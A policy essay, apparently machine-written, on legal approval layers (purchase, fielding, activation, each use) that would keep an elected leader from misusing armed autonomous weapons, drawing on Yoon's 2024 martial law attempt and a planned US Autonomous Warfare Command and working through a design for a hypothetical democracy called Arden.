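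Vague missions undo this. "Site security" could describe guarding an airbase or sealing off a court, and an "exercise" can take place anywhere. A law could list places where no general mission applies, including legislatures, courts, election offices and broadcasters. Armed machines could enter these places only with a permission that names the building and has the consent of the institution inside it. South Korea's amended Martial Law Act now has a roughly similar rule for one building. In the United States, requiring the consent of one house of Congress would raise the *Chadha* problem again, so a statute might have to ban such entry outright and leave human police to deal with real threats there.

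### The agency that the law forgot

Yoon relied on the police and presidential guards as well as the army. Police were the first to close the Assembly, and when investigators tried to search his office on 11 December, the guards held them off for seven hours. He later used the guards to resist arrest. A law that bound only South Korea's defense ministry would not have covered the police or the guards.

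The American rules also cover only the Defense Department, so a federal police agency could buy an armed robot without any of the Pentagon's reviews, or borrow one from the army. The law should require approval for the weapon no matter who holds it, and treat every loan or transfer as a new fielding. It should also name contractors and any state or foreign force that acts at the government's request, because otherwise the president could avoid the approval by having them hold the weapons.

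### Approvers he can appoint, bypass or leave unappointed

Yoon had trusted people in important posts, including a defense minister who had attended the same high school as he did. A source in The Korea Times (2024) blamed the operation on a faction of the school's graduates. If a leader trying to seize power appoints every approver, he has almost as much control as if he were the only approver.

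But Yoon's cabinet shows that even approvers who seem loyal may balk, and that he could go ahead without them. The prime minister and the relevant ministers did not sign the declaration, but the troops moved because no one in the chain of command waited for their signatures. The courts found that Yoon later falsified the official proclamation to hide the missing signatures and then destroyed it. A rule that accepts paperwork after the event invites this, so the person or machine that carries out the order has to check the signatures first.

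A president can also weaken an approving body by leaving its seats empty. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court needed six votes to remove Yoon and had only eight of its nine justices, two of whom were due to retire on 18 April 2025. After that date, one dissent would have kept him in office. Vacancies make approval of armed AI harder to get if the law requires four signatures, but easier if it requires a majority of the signers in office, because a president could then reduce the number needed to one or two. The law should therefore fix the number of signatures and let signers stay until their successors take over.

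### An Autonomous Warfare Command without a statute

The planned American Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, but it still needs authorization from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November 2026 from Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials who run the project and report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

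The memo sets a deadline of 31 December for conferring with Congress about the powers the command needs, and one of 7 January for sending the president a candidate to lead it. The new Congress meets on 3 January, between the two deadlines. Under the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

Read narrowly, that is an ordinary statement. Secretaries delegate powers all the time, and Hegseth can delegate only the powers he has. He could not give the command money that Congress has refused, and the memo does not mention avoiding weapons reviews. The project also has a fallback that needs less from Congress. CSIS reports that Hegseth told legislators in April to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit under an existing command. A secretary can generally create one without a new law.

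The line matters to a drafter because it shows that if Congress did nothing, the project would still go ahead, with fewer powers, toward the same target of 1 October 2027. Legislators who opposed the command would therefore have to pass a restriction, which the president could veto.

Delegation can also move a decision to someone an approval rule doesn't cover. Suppose a law barred the secretaries of the army, navy and air force from fielding an autonomous weapon without Congress's consent. The new command would have no such secretary, but the Pentagon wants it to have "service-like authorities", the kind of power the services use to buy equipment and train people. Its commander might then be able to order fielding without consent. The law should apply to the act of fielding, whoever orders it, and provide that no delegation or reorganization removes a required approval.

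There can be good reason to put buying and operating under one headquarters. Congress gave Special Operations Command its own buying power in the 1980s because the services had neglected its needs. But an internal check weakens when the buyer, the tester and the user all want the same four-star general's approval. That is a reason to have at least one approver outside the Pentagon before the command starts work.

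### An emergency made to order

Yoon claimed an emergency that did not exist. The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly's impeachments and budget cuts had caused no crisis that could justify martial law, and it rejected his argument that he had meant only to warn the public. If an approval law had let the president waive it on his own finding of an emergency, Yoon could have waived it by making the same claim.

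The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea. The judges found that he approved the flights to create conditions for declaring martial law, and called the attempt to provoke the North "highly reprehensible".

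If North Korea had shelled a border post in response to the drones, South Korea would have suffered a genuine armed attack. A clause allowing emergency use of armed machines once an attack has begun would then have applied, and an honest outside signer might have agreed. This is a strong reason to keep emergency permissions from covering weapons inside the country, even after a real attack. A law on autonomous weapons might not have covered the drones, because they were reportedly dropping leaflets. To guard against such provocations, a legislature could require prompt notice of any military drone flight over a hostile state, armed or not. Notice would not stop the flight, but members would know who had started the crisis when the president asked them to ratify an emergency.

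### Rival armed forces

Some rulers guard against coups by creating armed forces outside the regular military, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The AI equivalent would be to give different agencies separate fleets, so that no single commander could seize power unopposed.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing using 16 case studies and data on security forces across countries and over time. She found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed but no less frequent, and that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

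*How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 sources, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). Its case studies include 12 failed coups and four successful ones. In those cases, rival forces helped stop coups mainly because their members had a reason to fight back, since a new regime might disband or demote them. The difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces mattered less.

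The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that new militias and new intelligence services raised the chance of a coup attempt the next year. Presidential guards and militarized police showed no statistically significant link, though Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, created a presidential guard and lost power in a coup in 1966. De Bruin also found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. She acknowledges she cannot rule out that rulers who already face a high risk of a coup are more likely to create new forces, which could also explain the extra attempts.

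Her evidence applies only indirectly to a president who tries to seize more power. She studied military coups against rulers, mostly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States, and her book does not cover rulers who seize more power for themselves. A rival force that answers to such a ruler would be on his side, as Yoon's guards were when they protected him from investigators. A second AI fleet under the same president would do little to restrain him, though one under state governors might.

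The mechanism De Bruin found may also not carry over to machines. Soldiers resist a coup partly because they fear for their careers, which robots do not have. Two automated fleets would check each other only if their human commanders had different superiors and something to lose. Dividing power by sharing out approvals seems safer than sharing out armed fleets, because a judge who holds a signing key does not threaten any army unit's budget or standing. De Bruin did not test that comparison.

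## Combining approval points: a worked design

The table scores each of the four approval points on how easily an outsider can catch and stop a breach, how well it holds up in a real emergency, and how much it hinders a usurper. None does well on all three. The scores are judgments from a few cases, and someone else reading the same cases could move a score by a step.

| Approval point | Enforceable | Robust in an emergency | Resists a usurper |
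| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Good. Germany's defense ministry cannot sign a contract over €25 million until a parliamentary committee votes. | Good. The committee approved missiles for the Heron drone 41 days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and an army can fight with its stocks meanwhile. | Poor. President Yoon bought nothing for the night of 3 December 2024. |
| Fielding | Fair. California sued within two days over soldiers everyone could see, but few people would notice drones in a container. | Good. The Bundestag approved 1,200 soldiers three days after the cabinet agreed to send them. | Fair. Trump pulled the National Guard out of three cities after losing in court, but some of Yoon's units were already based near Seoul. |
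| Activation | Fair. Thor missiles needed a British and an American key, but Minuteman crews apparently needed no outside code until 1977. | Poor for missile defense, fair otherwise. Ballistic missiles can arrive in 12 minutes, but most counterattacks can wait an hour. | Good if he did not choose the signers. Yoon would have had to find several willing ones late at night. |
| Each use | Poor. An Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. | Poor. Nobody can review more than 120 missiles in 12 minutes. | Poor. Yoon's soldiers could block doors and remove people without firing. |

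Requiring all four approvals for every weapon would stop a ship from defending itself and use up the legislature's time on machines that a usurper wouldn't want. A drafter can instead sort weapons by how much harm an hour's delay would do and how useful they would be for seizing power. Interceptors must fire at once and are nearly useless for seizing power. Armed robots in a city can usually wait, because human police can act in the meantime, and a usurper would want them more than any other machine. Strike drones for foreign wars fall between the two.

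### Three classes in Arden

Suppose a democracy called Arden has an elected president who commands the armed forces, a legislature that can approve a step by majority vote, twelve regions with elected governors, and independent courts. The legislature must vote within 14 days of a request. An American version would need a joint resolution of approval wherever Arden's legislature votes.

Arden's law also names five outside signers for activation. Three are governors, drawn by lot each January, with at most two from the president's party. The other two are senior judges whom their fellow judges elect.

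| | Interceptors at bases and on ships | Strike drones for use abroad | Armed or crowd-control robots at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | Legislature approves the kind of target and a maximum number | Legislature approves each type and a maximum number | Same as strike drones, in two public votes a week apart |
| Fielding | Legislature approves one list of sites a year | Legislature approves system, software, mission, area and number | Legislature approves system and tasks, and the region's governor consents |
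| Activation | Standing permission against uncrewed objects in flight | President and four of the five signers | Region's governor and four of the five signers |
| Each use | Crew supervises, with no outside consent | Commander decides, but a judge must approve a planned strike on a named person | Officer at the scene selects each person, and a judge must approve lethal force |
| Silence | Blocks new purchases and sites, but existing sites continue for one more year | Blocks | Blocks |
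| Lapse | Purchase after three years, sites after one | Purchase after three years, fielding after one, activation after 72 hours | Purchase after three years, fielding after one, activation after 24 hours |
| Emergency | Army may open a new site at once, but its interceptors lock after 30 days without a vote | President and two signers for 72 hours, then four signers up to the tenth day | No emergency route |

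A machine that fits two classes falls under the stricter one. An interceptor that can also attack people on the ground, with no lock blocking that mode, needs the approvals for a strike drone, or for a domestic robot if the army keeps it at home.

### Interceptors

Arden's standing permission borrows from Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate. The bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a defined area for a defined period against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at "materiel" targets. But its definition of materiel includes military aircraft and vehicles even when people are aboard, so a crewed jet would qualify. Arden's crews may fire at a crewed aircraft only if a person selects it, a rule that reflects the lesson of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado.

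Arden is looser in another respect. The bill's exception protects bases with personnel and vehicles or ships with people aboard, so it would leave out an unstaffed ammunition depot. Arden covers the depot because shooting down a drone is no more dangerous over an empty building than over a full one.

A missed vote has a different effect for existing interceptor sites because it could otherwise leave a base undefended on a date the enemy knows in advance. Legislatures do miss votes, often because of unrelated disputes. The extra year gives everyone time to notice the missed vote and would be of almost no use to a usurper.

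A reasonable opponent would drop the purchase cap and the list of sites. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." Vincent also reports that Hegseth wrote in his November memo that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

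The opponent is right that Arden shouldn't approve interceptors by product name, because new jammers, nets and guns appear faster than any legislature could approve them one at a time. Arden instead approves interceptors by what their software can hit, and the army may buy any model that fits the approval. There should still be a cap, though a generous one, because an update could let some interceptors attack people.

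### Strike drones abroad

Arden renews its fielding approvals every year, instead of every three as in Gillibrand's bill, so that the vote keeps up with software changes and can be held on the same date as the budget. The auditors, rather than the defense secretary, certify that a weapon has stayed within its limits, because the secretary would be judging his own department.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could make the rules expire after one or two years, so that it has to fix whatever has become outdated. This is a good idea for testing standards but a bad one for an approval requirement, because if the requirement expired during a deadlock, the army could field systems without approval. In Arden, permissions expire, but the requirement to obtain them stays in force unless the legislature votes to change it. The legislature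 reviews the law after two years.

At activation, the signers check only that a fielding law is in force, that the planned operation fits the law's limits on mission, area and numbers, and that the software is the approved version. A judge or a governor's staff can do that in an hour without forming an opinion on strategy. With the odds assumed for the activation lock, a request would fail for lack of a fourth signer about once in four months of continuous fighting. Staff can request a new permission a day before the old one runs out, so a failure would normally mean a second round of phone calls.

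The judge's approval to target a named person is Arden's only outside check on individual strikes abroad. It suits these cases because their files already take weeks, as the American average of 58 days suggests. A cleared lawyer argues against each request so that the judge hears both sides.

Many officers would object that once the legislature has approved a war, commanders should run it. They could cite Hegseth's January AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, which holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They could also cite enemy weapons such as Russia's V2U attack drone. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator, even when jamming has cut its radio link.

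The signers slow the start of an operation, but not a drone that is already active, which can react as fast as the V2U. The delay is still a drawback, and the benefit is smaller here than at home, since the legislature has already voted and a usurper can do little with drones that work only in a foreign region. If Arden's drafters have to compromise, they should do it here by accepting 30-day permissions. The boundary of the area should stay inside the signed message, so that nobody could turn the drones toward Arden's own cities without four new signatures.

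Arden keeps the two signers for starting an emergency because a counterattack, unlike an interception, can wait for two telephone calls. The same officers would want the president to be able to start an emergency alone.

### Robots at home

The domestic class covers any mobile machine with no one aboard that can injure people, hold them or block their way, whoever owns it. It includes machines that an operator steers by hand, many of which an autonomy test would miss. Under Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate, a military robot that sprayed tear gas at a crowd its operator had chosen would probably count as semi-autonomous, so the Pentagon would need only a certificate to field it.

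Such machines are dangerous at home because a few people can control many of them. Arden therefore allows each officer at most three robots and requires the officer to be at the scene. Forethought has suggested limiting the autonomous force that any one person can command. A low ratio of robots to officers also restores some of the old check on unlawful orders, because a force of 600 robots would need 200 officers, and each of them could stall, as many Korean soldiers did.

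The two votes a week apart come from San Francisco, where public protest between the votes changed the result. The governor's consent follows the National Guard cases. Arden's capital has an elected governor, which Washington lacks, so the president has no city where he can skip this step. All five signers are still available at home, but the extra signature lowers the chance of reaching enough people from about 98 to 93 percent. The drop is acceptable because police officers are on duty even if the robots stay locked.

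A police chief would want an emergency route, at least for armed attackers. The request is serious because in some cases an officer will be shot doing what a robot could have done. Arden lets a judge approve lethal force by telephone in a long standoff like the one in Dallas, and leaves faster-moving situations to human officers. The drafters accept some risk to police to prevent anyone from using armed robots by declaring a false emergency.

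Others would ban these machines outright, and that may well be the better rule. A ban is much easier to audit, because finding one armed robot proves a breach and nobody has to check whether it was authorized. It should also cover crowd-control machines. A ban limited to guns and explosives would have prevented the robot killing in Dallas, but it would not stop a line of machines from blocking the doors of a parliament.

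### Layers that fail together

Three approvals protect Arden better than one only if no single trick defeats all three. Suppose a usurper has a 0.5 chance of getting around purchase approval, since he may inherit the weapons, and a 0.2 chance of getting around each of the other two, fielding and activation. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the three approvals fail independently, he gets around all three with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent.

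If one person controls every approver, whatever gets him past the hardest approval also gets him past the other two. The chance that all three fail can then rise to 20 percent, the chance that the hardest one fails. It can't go higher under the assumed failure rates, because all three can't fail more often than any one of them does. A president who could replace every approver at will would also raise those rates, so the combined chance could exceed 20 percent.

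| Assumption | Chance that all three fail |
| --- | --- |
| Approvals fail independently | 2% |
| One party controls the legislature, so purchase and fielding fail together, but the signers are independent | 4% |
| One person controls every approver in one case out of ten, and approvals are otherwise independent | 10.5% |
| One person controls every approver | Up to 20% |

The 4 percent row is the realistic starting point for Arden because the same legislature votes on both purchase and fielding. A loyal majority would approve both, leaving the signers as the only real second check.

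In the 10.5 percent row, each approval keeps its overall odds of being bypassed, so in the nine cases out of ten without a common controller those odds have to drop to 0.44, 0.11 and 0.11. Their product is about 0.5 percent, and the 10 percent of cases in which one person controls everyone make up the rest. Suppose Arden then added a fourth approval that a usurper could also get around one time in five. If the same person could capture it along with the others, the total would fall only from 10.5 to 10.1 percent. If he could not, it would fall to 2.1 percent, a larger drop than Arden would get from adding several approvers he could capture.

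The American plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command moves toward a single controller. Vincent reports that its approved mission covers both building unmanned weapons and delivering combat power. The Senate committee's draft defense act instead proposes a robotics command that, according to the Arms Control Association, would prepare and train forces but employ them through other combatant commands. Separating the people who prepare the weapons from the people who use them would help guard against a reckless commander. Both groups would still answer to the defense secretary, so they would count as only one layer of protection against a president.

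One false label can also defeat every later approval if an agency can label a machine "not a weapon" at purchase and the label stays with the machine. In Arden, the legislature's lawyers classify each machine when it is bought, the auditors test it again before fielding, and every machine that can carry a weapon has the lock, whatever its label. The lock also covers the targeting software, which CSIS would treat as a weapon system itself.

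The software supplier is another shared weak point. Forethought's 2025 report on coups recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one company writes both a drone's autopilot and its lock, a single bribed engineer could defeat the lock in every drone of that type. Arden requires the two to come from different companies and accepts that their parts will sometimes work badly together. The signers also use a communications network that the army doesn't run.

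### What the auditors check

Arden's auditors answer to the legislature, and the law sets their budget as a share of spending on the weapons they inspect. Otherwise the executive could weaken oversight by cutting the auditors' budget without changing any rules. The Pentagon's proposed two-thirds cut to its own testing office might have this effect. For scale, 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's $54 billion request for its drone group would be about $54 million.

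| Check each quarter | Warning sign |
| --- | --- |
| Waivers, with their length and every extension | A waiver with no end date, or one in its third year |
| Notices that arrived late | A weapon saw combat before the notice came |
| Time spent per review | The shortest tenth of reviews last seconds, or the median falls as the workload rises |
| Refusals and changes requested | A whole year with neither |
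| Systems reclassified | The label changed but the machine did not |
| Rehearsal in which one institution says no (once a year) | A weapon unlocked anyway, or staff found another route |

American law already requires the Pentagon to report some of this information. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, it must list each year, through 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons that its officials approved, granted a waiver from review, are still reviewing or did not approve. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, extended the list of waivers to cover legal reviews. But the Pentagon must give dates only for approvals and waivers, so Congress cannot tell how long a refused weapon spent in review. The Pentagon also doesn't have to report changes that reviewers demanded before approving a weapon. Basumallik and colleagues add that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later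 reports even if it is still in effect.

An auditor can catch late notices more easily with two records of the same event. Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate would require AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if a model is stolen or someone tampers with its safety filters or update system. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Auditors who could see both reports would know whether the Pentagon had held back its notice to the committees. Arden would apply the same rule to tampering with a lock.

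A year without refusals could mean that the army makes only sensible requests, so the auditors also count requests that approvers sent back for changes. Such requests made up about a quarter of applications to the American surveillance court in one sample. Arden should not set a target for refusals, because approvers would meet it by turning down something harmless. It should also record the reasons for approvals, since a log of refusals alone, like the one in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, makes every refusal look like a mistake.

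To count reclassified systems, auditors have to test the machine as well as read its manual, because the two can differ widely. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Auditors could partly settle such a disagreement by cutting a drone's radio link on a test range and watching whether it attacks a target that nobody selected.

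Staff who notice a breach need a safe way to report it. Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress and designating logs of government AI use as federal records. A prosecutor could then charge an official who wiped a log with destroying a federal record, without proving why he did it.

Once a year the auditors pick one approver at random and ask it to refuse a realistic request without warning anyone else. The drones carry dummy warheads, and the interceptors stay out of the exercise. The auditors time how long the refusal takes to reach the unit, check that every drone stays locked, and watch whether staff resubmit the request as an emergency or seek a more lenient signer. If the legislature is picked, it refuses a fictitious purchase, and the auditors check whether the finance ministry would pay the invoice.

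The rehearsal also tests whether the unit can still do its job with human-controlled weapons. If it can't, the army will resist the lock in a real war, with good reason. The Senate draft addresses part of this by having the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential fighting skills, according to the Arms Control Association.

Rehearsals sometimes expose delays that frighten people. After the American practice alert of 1955 exposed one, the government left the civilian custodians of nuclear weapons no decision to make. Arden's auditors therefore publish the cause of each delay along with its length, so that a fault such as a failed telephone can be fixed without removing a signer. Only the legislature may change the number of signatures.
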